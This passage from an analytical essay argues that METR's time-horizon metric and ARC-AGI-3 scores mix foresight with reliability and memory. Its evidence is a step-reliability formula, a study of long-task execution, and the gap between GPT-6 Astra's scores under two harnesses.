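Another popular measure, the "time horizon" reported by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has a name that suggests foresight. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1", from January 2026, gave 214 minutes for GPT-5. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers values above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. A correction in March had also lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

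These hours measure how long the tasks take people, not how far ahead the model looks. Correcting the spelling in a thousand pages could take a person several days, yet each correction is independent of the next. A chess player may spend two minutes on a move that requires looking ahead five moves by each player. In many long programming tasks, a model can also run the program, see an error and fix it. A longer time horizon may therefore come from better planning, better reactions to feedback or fewer careless mistakes.

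Reliability alone can have a large effect. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p and can't recover from a mistake, it has an even chance of finishing a task of n steps when

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

At p = 0.99, that is 69 steps. At p = 0.999, it is 693, although the model looks no further ahead than before.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models carry out a plan, separately from how well they make one. They gave the models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so the models only had to look up given items and keep a running total. Larger models stayed correct for many more turns, even compared with smaller models that were almost perfect on a single turn. Models also became more likely to make mistakes when the text they were working from contained their own earlier mistakes. Increasing model size alone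 didn't fix this, but reasoning before each answer reduced it.

Scale therefore improved performance on a long task that required no foresight. If we measured foresight by success on long tasks, it would appear to rise with computing power even if the models' ability to plan had stayed the same. We could also underestimate foresight, because a model that makes an excellent plan can still fail at step 40 through an arithmetic error.

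### The same model with two memories

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing foresight because the player has to make the plan. Its turn-based games have no instructions, so the player must find out how each game works and what the goal is, then plan how to reach it. Scores depend on whether the player succeeds and how few actions it needs.

In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day, using two different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives these results for different amounts of reasoning:

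| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (thousands) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26 | $17 |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37 | $18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41 | $19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48 | $19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38 | $21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50 | $23 |

More computation can't explain the gap. Both runs used the same trained network, and the run with the higher score cost less. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and was about 3.7 times as fast. Astra also did far better with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

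Memory management is the most likely explanation. If a player works out that a lever turns a bridge but loses its reasoning, it may have to work this out again. The Provider Adapter preserves the reasoning, so the model can reuse earlier run-time computation with little extra computation. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining reasoning and compressing long histories had already tripled the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that came before Astra.

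The effect of reasoning effort also depended on memory. Raising effort from low to maximum increased the score by 45 percentage points with the Standard harness but by less than one point with the Provider Adapter. Part of this difference arises because a player scoring 98% has little room to improve. In harder games, effort might still matter even when memory is good.

Foresight plays some part in these games. With the Standard harness, Astra's notes included ordered plans of several moves. In a separate test where it could write and run code, it built a model of moving patrols in a maze and compared its predictions with what it saw. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. But efficient play can come from learning the rules quickly as well as from looking further ahead, and a single score combines the two.

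The comparison passes the third test of separation in a limited sense. Astra had the same training with both harnesses but acted more effectively with the one that used less run-time computation. However, the harnesses also differed in what they let the model remember, and memory is part of computing power. An experimenter could isolate foresight by giving Astra a complete description of each game's rules and current state with both harnesses. If the gap then disappeared, lost information had caused it. If some of the gap remained, the experimenter could test whether it widened as levels required planning more moves ahead.
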